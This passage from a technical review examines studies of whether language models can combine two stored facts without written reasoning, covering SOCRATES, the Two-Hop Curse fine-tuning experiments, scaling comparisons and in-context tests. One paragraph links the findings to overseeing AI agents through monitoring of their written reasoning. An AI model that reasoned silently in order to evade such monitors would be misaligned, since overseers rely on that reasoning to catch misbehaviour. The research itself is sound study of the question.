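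Even the 6% for years may overstate how often the models recall the year. A model that knew only roughly when Cayabyab was born, say in the 1950s, and named a chemistry laureate from that decade would be right about one time in ten. The deletion test doesn't catch this, because removing his name also removes the hint about the period. Such a model would be using something like the bridge entity without recalling the year itself. A shuffled-answer baseline like the one Balesni and colleagues used would catch this only if the answers were shuffled within a decade.

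### Larger against smaller, newer against older

Yang and colleagues compare model sizes within a family on shared questions, leaving out any that one of the compared models could guess. Larger models did better in every family, including the open Mistral models (12, 22 and 123 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 models (32 and 72 billion). GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, or 118 questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points, or 31 questions. Those figures imply shared sets of roughly 1,760 and 1,290 questions.

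The researchers describe the gain from size as marginal, and in absolute terms it is, especially compared with the much larger gain when models write out their steps. In relative terms it may be large. If GPT-4o got 10% of the shared questions right, GPT-4o mini got about 3%, which would make the larger model about three times as accurate, though both would nearly always fail. The trend could continue for several generations of models before the results were good. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published the sizes of these models, so comparing the closed pairs doesn't show how much extra size the improvement required.

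The paper compares models on shared questions only by size, not by generation, although its 41 models include two generations of Qwen, at 7 and 72 billion weights, and two of Gemma. A newer model might therefore score higher just because the facts it can recall make for easier questions. The original Gemma models are a poor baseline in any case. The charts omit any model with fewer than 30 usable questions, and both original Gemma chat models are missing, while both Gemma 2 chat models appear. The older pair seems to have recalled too few of the facts to earn a score.

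Nearly all of these models also came out within about a year of each other, so even a clean comparison would have covered only a short period of progress. The SOCRATES results for 2024 models are a baseline for later tests that use the same questions and rules.

### How far to trust the filter on closed models

The weak point of the co-occurrence filter is that it searches six public text collections, not GPT-4o's own training data, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. That data may include books, licensed archives or web pages that none of the six collections contain, and the head entity and the answer may appear together in it under spellings that Wikidata doesn't list. Yang and colleagues later worded their claim more carefully. The abstract of their first version said that they exclude questions whose head and answer "co-appear in pretraining corpora". The revised abstract, from May 2025,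 says that the two "might have co-appeared during training".

A missed co-occurrence hardly matters for the year questions, because it could only help a model answer correctly, and the models still got about 94% of them wrong. It matters a great deal for the country questions, where the score was above 80%, as one would expect if the answers had leaked.

The researchers therefore ran a second check on the country questions, using Google Search, whose index they put at about 400 billion documents. They dropped every question whose head and answer appeared together in any of them. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions, and their success rates fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, which would take a score of 84.5% to about 82%. This is decent evidence against leakage through web pages, though it rests on few questions and doesn't cover text that Google doesn't index.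 The check on names is less reassuring because it used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which are weaker than the best models in the test. GPT-4o could probably tell the country of some universities from their names when the weaker models could not, though it would still have had to get from the country to the anthem.

OLMo 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a proper check because its developers released all of its training text, in order, along with 557 snapshots of the model taken during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore confirm that the head and the answer of a question never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 such questions where OLMo knew both single facts at some point in training and could never guess the answer. It answered 13 of them correctly at some stage, in 12 cases only after it had learned both facts. One question was about the anthem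 of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. The model first learned that the university is in the Philippines and that the Philippine anthem is "Lupang Hinirang", and later began to answer the combined question correctly.

Those 12 cases show that ordinary training can teach a model to combine two facts it has never seen together, which the closed models could not show. They don't give a reliable rate, because a model with 557 chances to get a question right will get some right by luck. Twelve successes in a small model are also weak evidence of how often GPT-4o does the same.

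The filter can also be too strict. The researchers applied the same search to Compositional Celebrities, the dataset from Press and colleagues' 2022 paper, and found that for 85% of its 8,693 questions, the head and the answer appear together in at least one Dolma document. For questions about the rounded latitude of a celebrity's birth country, the figure was 100%. A latitude is a small whole number that appears somewhere in almost any long page about a celebrity, and a model doesn't learn a shortcut from that. The 85% is therefore the share of questions where a shortcut is possible, and the share of answers that came from one is probably much lower.

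Searching web documents would not detect another kind of leak. Wikidata is public, and a developer could turn its facts into millions of artificial training sentences, including some that chain two facts together. A model trained on them would have seen many of the answers directly. The researchers can't rule this out for closed models, but they argue that it is unlikely, because a model that had learned the chains would have scored far higher than 8% without written steps.

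That argument holds only while scores are low. If a later model scored 60% on the year questions, it might have become much better at combining facts, or its developer might have trained it on chained Wikidata facts or on SOCRATES itself, which is free to download. The first version of the paper also limited the test to models that don't do hidden reasoning behind a commercial interface, and fewer of the leading models have met that condition since 2024.

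## GPT-4-class models and newly taught facts, 2024 to 2025

Searching public text cannot settle whether a closed model has already read the answer to a two-hop question. A cleaner test is to teach the model facts that nobody has written down before. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, November 2024) reported that models failed completely when they had to combine two such facts without writing out their reasoning. The 2025 revision, more mildly titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, added an experiment in which models succeeded. It opens with a more conventional comparison of commercial and open models on real facts.

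### Eighteen models on real facts

For this comparison, Balesni and colleagues drew 1,500 questions at random from 71,569 that Biran's team had compiled for *Hopping Too Late*, such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" Each model answered once step by step and once with "a single noun phrase, without any reasoning". GPT-4o then marked the answers.

| Developer | Models | Version dates |
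|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | January, May and July 2024 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview; GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | February 2025; April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus; Claude 3 Haiku | February 2024; March 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet; Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024; February 2025 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights | 2024 |
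| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion weights | 2024 |

An appendix mentions 19 models, including some from the Claude 4 family, but the list of exact versions has these 18 and no Claude 4 model. The researchers left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series because testers can't always stop those models from reasoning before they answer.

Balesni and colleagues applied the one-hop filter and the deletion test against guessing to each model separately. Their chart shows the gap between a model's accuracy with and without written steps, which is not quite the compositionality gap. All nine models in the 2024 version did much better with written steps, including the strongest, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. With 18 models, the researchers observed that the gap "may be reducing with model scale". They report the accuracies only in a chart.

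The comparison meets two of the four conditions for comparing generations, since every model got the same prompt and no model in the list reasons in hidden text. But the one-hop filter gives each model its own set of questions, which could hide an improvement. Memorised answers could also raise a larger model's score without written steps even if it were no better at combining facts, because it retains more of what it has read, including pages that mention both the record label's founder and the band. The deletion test detects answers that a model can guess from part of the question, but not answers it has memorised for the whole question.

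Scale is also hard to define here. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so the only clean comparisons by size are among three Llama 3.1 models and between two Qwen 2.5 models. The model versions span only 15 months, from January 2024 to April 2025, although GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to an older generation than its date suggests. Balesni and colleagues write in their abstract that it "remains unclear how this ability scales with model size". The chart is not strong evidence of a trend, but it is a reason to look for one with a better test.

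Accuracy also varied widely between types of question. In the 2024 version, Llama 3.1 405B got no answers right without written steps in around half of the question categories, and the other models got none right in most of them. With written steps, the models had at least partial success in most categories. Balesni and colleagues guessed that the successes without written steps came from categories whose two facts often appear together in training text, which might also explain the split between countries and years in SOCRATES. A score of zero may overstate a model's weakness in a category, though, because the 1,500 questions were spread over many categories, leaving few in each. A model with a true accuracy of 10% has a 35% chance of missing every question in a category of ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

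### Teaching a model about people who don't exist

For the controlled experiment, the researchers invented characters from a "Spouses" saga. Each chain links a character to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because the researchers wanted each to be a single token for Llama 3.

The researchers taught the facts by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a small set of new text. The text covered 693 chains of two linked facts. For 450 of them, it included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a written step ("The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing") and once with the city alone. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions about those characters became the test. The researchers wrote each question and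 answer in 30 ways, which made 68,580 training examples (450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30).

The 450 complete chains demonstrated the task to the models through 13,500 examples of a two-hop question with an immediate answer. This was plenty of practice for a model that could learn to combine facts in a single pass. A model could also do well on these examples by memorising 450 answers, but that would not help it with the 243 chains in the test.

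The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in this way. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly and answered most of the test questions when they could write out the intermediate step. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini on these written answers, which the researchers found odd and thought might be due to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All four models performed at chance when they had to answer without writing it out. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy was 0% over three training runs.

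The researchers allowed the open models to answer only with a city from the test, so if the 243 cities are all different, a blind guess has a 1 in 243 chance (0.4%) of being right. A score of zero on 243 questions makes it unlikely that the true accuracy is above about 1.2%.

Accuracy could still miss a weak ability. If fine-tuning had raised the probability of the right city from 0.4% to 5%, but some other city stood at 6%, the answer would still be wrong. The researchers therefore also looked at the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer:

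$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct city})$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over 243 cities would have a loss of ln 243 ≈ 5.5, and one that gave the right city 5% would have a loss of 3.0. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the correct cities stayed nearly identical throughout training to the loss on shuffled ones, so neither model had learned anything about which city went with which character. (The researchers could not calculate this for the OpenAI models.)

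Llama 3 8B's answers without written steps stayed at chance when the researchers left out the training examples with written steps, and also when they left out all the two-hop examples. Its answers with written steps got much worse in both cases.

GPT-4o had beaten GPT-4o mini on real facts in SOCRATES. In this test, which used invented facts, both scored at the floor, so the result can't show whether one model is closer to succeeding than the other.

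### Two attempts to repair the failure

If the failure came from the birthplace fact being stored too early in the network, then storing the facts in the right order of layers should fix it. Balesni and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They first taught the marriages while training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while training only layers 12 to 24, and finally the two-hop examples while training all layers. They ran the sequence twice to keep the later stages from erasing what the earlier ones had taught.

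The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged the model's recall of single facts and its answers with written steps, though both stayed above zero. A control run used the stages but left all layers trainable, to separate this damage from the effect of layer order. The result counts against layer order as the whole explanation, but putting the facts in the right layers might still be necessary.

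The other repair aimed at the bridge entity. Ordinary training only rewards a model for the right final answer and is indifferent to whether it got there by memory or by two lookups. The researchers added a second reward for thinking of the spouse along the way:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $c$ is a small weight, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is low when the model's internal state already points to the bridge entity. The researchers took that state from the output of layer 10, at the last word of the phrase describing the spouse. They tried two versions of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$. One turned the state into token probabilities, much as the TwoHopFact study had done to measure recall, and penalised a low probability for the spouse's name. The other compared the state with the vector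 that represents that name as an input to the model.

The extra loss fell to zero on the training chains, so the model learned to produce the right spouse in layer 10 for those chains. It did not do so for the test chains, where the extra loss was unstable in the first version and soon showed signs of overfitting in the second, and latent accuracy did not improve.

The model could correctly answer direct questions about whom each test character had married, but training it to recall other characters' spouses inside a two-hop question didn't carry over to the test characters. This looks like a failure at the first lookup, which the TwoHopFact study had found to work fairly well for real facts and to improve with model size. But layer 10 may be too early for a newly taught fact to surface. The extra term also rewarded only recalling the spouse, not using the spouse to look up a city. Balesni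 and colleagues considered a term that would reward this second step, but thought it too hard to compute for a model of this size.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning when the two facts always appeared in the same training document, in passages such as "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing". The rest of the experiment was unchanged.

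In the revised paper, the researchers count this as a success at composing facts, but it is a weak one. When the two sentences are adjacent, "Russ" predicts "Showing" directly, which the researchers gave in the 2024 version as a likely reason why this condition is easier. SOCRATES would exclude all of these questions because it rejects any question whose head entity and answer appear in the same document.

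The researchers then put other material between the two facts. Remarks about Russ's height and the couple's climbing trips barely affected accuracy. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even with ten, the loss was lower than for shuffled answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had still learned some two-hop reasoning.

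A simpler explanation is that the model remembers only which names and cities appeared in the same document, not who married whom. With three other couples present, it would pick the right city out of four up to 25% of the time. With ten, it would be right up to 9% of the time, and its loss could fall to about ln 11 ≈ 2.4, compared with 5.5 if it spread probability evenly over all the test cities. A fairer baseline would be how often the model names each of the other cities in the document. If it named the right city clearly more often than any of them, it would have to know something about the marriages.

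Llama 3 8B also got some answers right without any fine-tuning when the facts were in the prompt. The prompt contained eleven chains, ten of them irrelevant, with all the facts in random order. The model doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights, since a single forward pass can use both sentences. As with the shared documents, naming a city at random from the prompt would be right about 9% of the time.

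### One invented fact and one familiar one

In the revised version, Balesni and colleagues added the experiment that changed their conclusion. They taught a model an invented fact about a person, such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", and then asked, "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?" The model had learned in its ordinary training who created Python. Kevin is made up, so no document the model read could have mentioned him together with Guido van Rossum, Python's creator.

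This time models often answered correctly without any written steps. The researchers estimated average accuracy at around 20%, though it varied a lot with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer. The same kind of model had scored zero when both facts were invented.

A model could still answer correctly by guessing. If asked who created someone's favourite programming language, it could always name van Rossum and be right whenever the favourite was Python. The shuffled-answer comparison controls for this. Always naming van Rossum lowers the loss equally on the correct and shuffled answers, because his name appears equally often in both lists. Only a model that connects Kevin with Python has a lower loss on the correct answers than on the shuffled ones. By this measure too, the results depended on the type of question.

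The two experiments also differed in training. The researchers trained the open models on the examples once when both facts were invented, and 20 times when only one was. The longer training used a much lower learning rate (0.00000075, compared with 0.00001 for Llama 3 8B in the experiment with two invented facts). Slower, longer training may store a fact in a way that helps the model use it in new questions, so some of the difference between 0% and 20% could come from the training schedule and not from the familiar fact.

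### A limit on combining facts, or a product of fine-tuning

In 2024 Balesni and two colleagues thought they might have found a basic limit. They named it after the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that runs from B to A. Their four models knew every fact and could combine the facts in writing, but scored at chance when they couldn't write, and two direct attempts to fix the problem had failed. They could also answer the objection that fine-tuned facts differ from facts learned in a model's original training, because the two kinds seemed to behave alike in at least one respect. The three had helped find the reversal curse in fine-tuned models, and other researchers had found it in models that learned the facts in their original training.

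They proposed that the cause may be a difference in how the model represents the bridge entity as an output and as an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer without written reasoning, the model has to use the output of the first lookup as the input of the second. Writing out the intermediate step avoids the problem because the model produces the name as text and then processes that text as input.

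The Python result rules out the strongest version of this claim, that a model can never combine two separately learned facts in a single pass, but it fits a weaker version well. Python appears in a great many sentences, both as the thing being named and as the subject of further facts, so a model has had many chances to connect the two roles. Hay appears in only two facts and one two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues, who kept the number of two-hop examples for each single fact fixed, point out that in earlier work on very small models this number affected whether the model learned to combine facts or just memorised the answers.

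*The Two-Hop Curse* and its successor do not test an invented fact about a familiar thing, which would help to separate the possible causes. In the Python experiment, both the bridge entity and the second fact were familiar, while in the test with two invented facts, both were new. The missing test could pair "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" with an invented fact, say that Python's creator owns a certain invented boat. If models could combine these, the trouble with two invented facts would lie with unfamiliar bridge entities like Hay. If they couldn't, it would lie with using a fine-tuned fact as the second step. The Python result already shows that a fine-tuned fact can work as the first step.

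Another possible explanation is that models store newly taught facts in too few layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) measured how much two-hop material models of different sizes could learn. The results supported the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to give latent two-hop answers, but only once if it can write out its steps. That would make sense if a single pass needs a fact in an early layer when it comes first in a chain and in a later layer when it comes second. A fact that appears in many kinds of sentence in ordinary training might end up in both places, while one learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples might not.

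If a model needs a second copy of a fact in its later layers to combine it with another fact, then combining facts takes extra storage, and a larger model should have room to make more of its facts usable this way. An experiment with Llama 3 8B complicates this explanation. Training forced the model to store marriages in its early layers and birthplaces in its later ones, which is the arrangement a second copy would provide, but it still could not answer questions that combined them. A model may need both the right layers and a bridge entity, here the spouse, that it represents the same way as an output and as an input.

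The two versions of the paper have different implications for research on overseeing AI systems. A hard limit on combining facts without written reasoning would have reassured people who rely on reading an AI agent's written steps. The later result weakens that reassurance, but success on one combination in five doesn't show that models can silently carry out plans of many steps. Balesni and colleagues concluded that two-hop questions are too simple a stand-in for the behaviour that overseers worry about. They recommend giving agents whole tasks while a second model monitors their written reasoning, and checking whether the monitor catches misbehaviour.

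## Does a larger model combine facts better? Llama 3, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o, 2025

Balesni and colleagues had noticed that written steps seemed to help larger models less, but most of the models they compared came from companies that don't publish sizes. In October 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick, of Brown University, measured the compositionality gap in two families of open models: Meta's Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion weights, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion. The gap fell with size in both families, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap didn't fall between the 70-billion and 405-billion Llama models.

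### Eighteen tasks, nine of them factual

Each of the 18 tasks applies two functions in turn to a starting item, written $g(f(x))$. For the song "Heartbreak Hotel", $f$ gives Elvis Presley and $g$ gives his birth year, 1935. Nine of the tasks chain two facts about the world like this. Three go from a book, song or film to the birth year of its author, artist or director, and two go from a park or landmark to the capital of its country. Two go from a person to the founding year or the founder of their university, and two go from a product to the chief executive or the headquarters of its maker.

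The other nine need little or no knowledge of that kind. Three translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, German or French. Four are arithmetic, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. One drops the last letter of a word and reverses the rest, and one shifts the hue of a colour and names the new colour.

Khandelwal and Pavlick took well-known facts, mainly from Wikidata and the film database IMDb. They left out parks and landmarks in their country's capital, because a model could get those right by naming the nearest city. They did not screen for shortcuts the way SOCRATES did, so a model could have learned to pair *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* directly with 1971, the birth year of its author, John Boyne.

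The prompts also differ from those in the other studies because their ten solved examples don't name the relation between an input and its answer. From a list of songs and years, the model has to infer that it should give the artist's birth year and not, say, the year the song was released. If it infers the wrong relation, it gets the question wrong for a reason that has little to do with combining facts. The gaps also can't be compared directly with the older GPT-3 results of Press and colleagues, who asked full questions in ordinary language.

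The gap counts only examples that pass the one-hop filter. Answers must match exactly, and the model always gives its most probable output. Some non-factual tasks allow a second route to the answer, such as doubling 922 and then adding 200. For those tasks, the model must also get the steps of that route right.

For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On three of the nine factual tasks (the artist's birth year and both university tasks), the model knew both steps and combined them correctly fewer than ten times, although the university tasks have nearly 5,000 examples each. Across the 18 tasks, the share of examples where the model knew both steps had no relation to how often it then combined them ($r^2 = 0.00$, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). $r^2$ was also 0.00 for Llama 3 8B and no higher than 0.05 for the two OLMo 2 models given the same test. Yang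 and colleagues had found a similar result for questions with a year as the bridge.

### The gap from 1 to 405 billion weights

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared model sizes on only four tasks, with 100 examples each. Two are factual and ask for the capital of the country a park is in and the birth year of a book's author. The other two are translating a word's opposite into Spanish and adding 100 to a number, then doubling the result. They chose these four to represent the different ways the model seemed to process tasks internally. Only about half of the examples behind the figures below therefore test two-hop factual recall.

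| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | None | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405B, instruction-tuned | None | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | None | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | None | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 41% |
| GPT-4o | None | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Up to 2,000 tokens | 31% |
| o4-mini | Up to 2,000 tokens | 18% |

The largest Llama 3 model combined 61% of the fact pairs it knew, and the smallest combined 28%. OLMo 2's rate rose from 26% for its smallest model to 51% for its largest. Llama gained 33 points over almost nine doublings in size, a little under four points per doubling, while OLMo gained 25 points over five doublings, or five points per doubling. But Llama's gains were uneven. If the gap, meaning the share of known pairs a model failed to combine, didn't shrink between 70B and 405B, it must already have been 39% or lower at 70B. The whole gain then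 came from the first six doublings, at more than five points each.

This result looks more favorable to scaling than the TwoHopFact study's, in which the measure of the second hop stayed flat between 7 and 70 billion weights. That study didn't check whether the models' answers were correct, so it could have missed such an improvement.

### Is the plateau real?

The 70B and 405B results aren't directly comparable because the models differ in training as well as size. The 70B model was a base model, trained only to continue text, and Khandelwal and Pavlick gave it a pattern to continue. The 405B model was instruction-tuned, meaning that Meta had trained it further to follow requests and hold conversations. It might therefore begin an explanation instead of giving the bare answer, and exact matching would mark that wrong. The one-hop filter helps somewhat, because it excludes questions where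 the model breaks the format on the single facts. It doesn't help if the model spells out its steps only on two-hop questions.

The bias could also be in the other direction, since practice at answering questions may help. Meta also released the 405B model without instruction tuning, so anyone with enough hardware could compare the two base models or the two instruction-tuned ones.

The sample is also small. Each model was asked at most 400 questions, and the filter removed some of them. If 280 remained, a gap of 39% would have a margin of error of nearly six points either way, and the difference between two such gaps would have a margin of roughly eight. The test might well miss a five-point advantage for the larger model.

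Pooling questions from different tasks could also hide an improvement. Suppose the 70B model knows both facts for all 100 park questions and 50 book questions, and misses 20% of the parks and 70% of the books. Its overall gap is 37% (55 of 150). Suppose the 405B model does equally well on parks, but knows both facts for 80 book questions and misses 60% of them. Its overall gap is 38% (68 of 180), even though its gap on books is ten points smaller.

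The most serious doubt comes from the prompts. The 70B model came much closer to closing the gap when the prompt described the task first, for example with "Add 100, multiply by 2." Part of its 39% was therefore probably a failure to work out what the examples had in common. This test excluded the instruction-tuned 405B model and OpenAI's models because their outputs were harder to constrain, which suggests that format was a problem for them too. It is unknown whether the plateau would remain with a clearer prompt.

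The evidence for the fall from 1B to 70B is stronger, because those were all base models given the same prompts. But a larger model may simply be better at guessing the task from ten examples.

### How much of the improvement is combining

A larger model could also narrow the gap by learning more direct links between, say, a book and a year. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of this by reading the middle layers of Llama 3 3B as if each were the last, much as the TwoHopFact study had done. In 82% of the examples the model answered correctly, the bridge entity showed up either strongly or hardly at all. It showed up hardly at all in nearly every film example, and strongly in nearly every example that went from a word to its opposite in Spanish.

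The trace was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$), so the direct route seems to work about as well as the stepwise one. The bridge entity also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong, so the model can evidently recall an entity such as John Boyne and still fail to use it.

The model's representation of the items did predict the route. The researchers fitted a linear map, a single matrix, from the vector for the starting item to the vector for the answer, using 100 examples per task, and tested it on the rest. Tasks where this map worked well tended to show no trace of the bridge ($r^2 = 0.53$). For films, the representation of a title may already carry information about the film's period, which narrows down the director's birth year. A model that uses this learned association between titles and years may never recall the director.

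The gap alone doesn't show which route improved across the size series. The tests of the inner layers only cover models with up to 13 billion weights, so they don't show whether the 70B model did better because it looked up more authors and their birth years or because it knew more about books. A deletion test wouldn't settle this either, because a direct link from a title to a year needs the whole title.

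### What 2,000 tokens of reasoning buy

The two reasoning models in the table did better than their counterparts without reasoning. The gap fell from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for DeepSeek-R1, and much more from GPT-4o to o4-mini. Both reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so these gains should be grouped with the chain-of-thought results.

The DeepSeek pair is easier to interpret because the company built R1 by further training the base model behind V3. Khandelwal and Pavlick don't speculate about why the OpenAI models differ, partly because both have access to external tools.

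R1 missed 31% of the questions even though it had space to reason. That is odd, because GPT-4o with written steps combined 92.8% of the facts it knew in SOCRATES, although almost every question there went through a year and R1's mixture included parks and capitals. Inability to combine facts shouldn't cause this many failures in a model that can write out both steps. R1 may have run out of tokens on some questions, misread the task from the ten examples, or given right answers in a form that exact matching rejected. V3 missed 41%, probably in part for the same reasons, so the gaps in the table may overstate how badly models combine facts silently.

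GPT-4o scored 49%, no better than OLMo 2 32B and worse than the largest Llama, which would be surprising for what was then OpenAI's main model. I would not rank the families on these numbers, though, because each model has its own set of questions after filtering. OpenAI also offers GPT-4o as a chat model, for which a bare list of inputs and outputs is an unusual prompt.

### Two facts in the prompt, and still near guessing

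A separate line of work removes stored facts from the test. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. A single run at the largest size cost about $100,000. Some models were transformers, the design behind Llama and GPT, and the rest were linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of accessing every earlier token.

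The two-hop test gives the birth years of three people with random names, followed by three new people who were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must give the birth year of one of the new people. The prompt is seven sentences, about 100 tokens, and contains all the facts needed. It starts with a short instruction and includes no solved examples. A model that picks one of the three years at random is right 33.3% of the time.

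Only the 8B transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. Every other configuration came within five points of guessing. Allen-Zhu used 1,000 questions, so the 8B result is well outside the margin of error, but it is still a poor score. If a model follows the link on a share $q$ of questions and guesses on the others, its accuracy is

$$q + \frac{1-q}{3}$$

and an accuracy of 50% implies $q = 25\%$. The transformers were following the link on about one question in four. Most of even this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements.

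The models could reliably do one step: when the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one, all 24 configurations trained on a trillion tokens scored at least 99.1%. The models still failed at two hops when the wording or answer format changed, or when the questions were about cities or colleges. They were otherwise reasonably capable by ordinary standards. One of the 8B transformers, with extra layers that mix neighbouring tokens, matched Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common benchmarks after training on about a fifteenth as many tokens.

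### Why this is a different problem from recalling stored facts

The layer in which a model stores each fact doesn't matter in the birth-year test, because the model has to find the facts in the text. Transformers do this through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model needs to find the sentence about the person named in the question, take the other name from it, and find the year next to that name. Because the birth years come first in the prompt, a model could in principle fetch the right year while reading the "same year" sentence, before it reaches the question.

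Zhang and colleagues' explanation for failures with stored facts can't explain this one. Their small model could answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had already been the second step in some training question, even when the first fact had appeared only on its own, but it failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own. This fits the experiment by Balesni and colleagues with an invented person and Python, where the second fact was familiar and the models often succeeded. In a prompt about random people, neither fact appeared in training, so the model needs to have learned the general procedure for following a link.

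Models can learn that procedure from suitable training. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on two-hop questions whose premises were in the prompt. It guessed for a long stretch of training, then its accuracy jumped to 100%. They also report that ordinary large models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. Allen-Zhu had earlier found that transformers with under 100 million weights became nearly perfect at multi-step retrieval when examples of it were spread throughout their training data.

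This suggests that the 8B models had enough capacity but too little training in combining facts. Allen-Zhu recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the training text well before a model has been trained on a trillion tokens. Harder questions may require a large number of examples. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-2-type models trained on artificial data could learn to reason over several steps without writing, but that the data they needed grew exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

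The 1B Llama model combined 28% of the pairs it knew, while far larger models could barely follow a link in a seven-sentence prompt, but the two tests differed. The Llama model had ten solved examples to copy, half of its tasks weren't factual, and its factual questions were about famous books and parks, where a direct association can supply the answer. The birth-year test rules out such associations by using random names and years. Its low score is therefore hard to dismiss, though it applies only to base models of at most 8 billion weights. The much larger open models that Detkov and colleagues tested in 2026 combine facts in the prompt far better than facts from memory.

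## Open models in 2026: known facts that are still not combined

Open models much larger than Allen-Zhu's can now easily link two facts in a prompt. In October 2026, Detkov and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology put the facts in the prompt under invented names, and the three models they report on in most detail answered every two-hop question correctly. When the same models had to recall both facts from their weights, they got 37% to 64% right, though they could state each fact when asked for it alone.

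### How ImplicitHop builds a chain

The facts come from Wikidata. Detkov and colleagues chose 30 relations that have only one right answer, such as a film's director or a person's father or birth year, and used only popular entities. From a starting entity, they followed relations at random for one to six steps. A path might go from *Jaws* to Steven Spielberg, to his father Arnold, and then to Arnold's birth year, 1917.

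They then removed chains that a model could answer without combining facts. They dropped a chain if Wikidata directly linked any two of its entities that weren't neighbours in the chain. For example, they would drop a chain from a film to its director to the director's country if Wikidata also listed that country as the film's own. They also dropped a chain if a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one, as Cambridge does in "University of Cambridge". They kept 200 chains of each length.

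These rules are looser than the co-occurrence filter behind SOCRATES. Wikidata may not link *Jaws* to 1946, the year Spielberg was born, but some of the many pages about the film could easily mention that year. Detkov and colleagues also don't describe a deletion test for guessing. Some of the correct answers from memory may therefore come from shortcuts.

Detkov and colleagues apply the one-hop filter to each model separately, so the two-hop scores from memory imply compositionality gaps of 36% to 63%. Each score is based on at most 200 chains. A score near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven points if all 200 passed the filter, and about ten if only 100 did. The 27-point difference between the best and worst models is probably more than noise, but smaller differences would be hard to interpret.

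Even the lowest of these scores is far above the 8% that the best models of 2024 reached on SOCRATES. Much of that difference may come from the questions, since nearly all of those in SOCRATES used a year to link the two facts. The relations that Detkov and colleagues give as examples (director, founder, father and birth year) all start from a person, a work or an organisation, so a year can only be the final answer.

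### Facts in the prompt against facts in the weights

For the test with facts in the prompt, Detkov and colleagues replaced every name in the chain with an invented one, so the model could not use what it had learned about the real entities. They also mixed in 16 decoy chains that used the same relations. If the question asks for a director's birth year, the prompt contains 17 directors and 17 birth years. A model that only looked for an answer of the right kind would be correct about 6% of the time (1 in 17).

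All three models scored 100% on two-hop questions with invented names. They did much worse from memory, even though the comparison, if anything, favors memory. The filter leaves only facts that the model can recall, which tend to be better known, and a shortcut could raise only the score from memory. The models have evidently learned how to follow a link from one fact to another, but they don't do this reliably when the facts are in their weights.

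When the models had to recall the facts from memory, accuracy fell to 12% or less on chains of four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, accuracy stayed at 94% or more up to three hops and then dropped, and at six hops only Kimi was clearly above chance, at 29%. But when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoys, the models got 36% to 71% of six-hop chains right.

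Real names also gave models an advantage in *SynthWorlds* (2025), which built two collections of documents with identical structure, one with real names and the other with invented ones. Models did better on multi-hop questions about the real-named world, and they kept part of that advantage even when they could consult the documents. So memory helps a model combine facts it can also read. That fits the poor scores from memory alone, because a model with the text in front of it needs its stored knowledge only to confirm a link or fill in one it missed.

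### Which models these are

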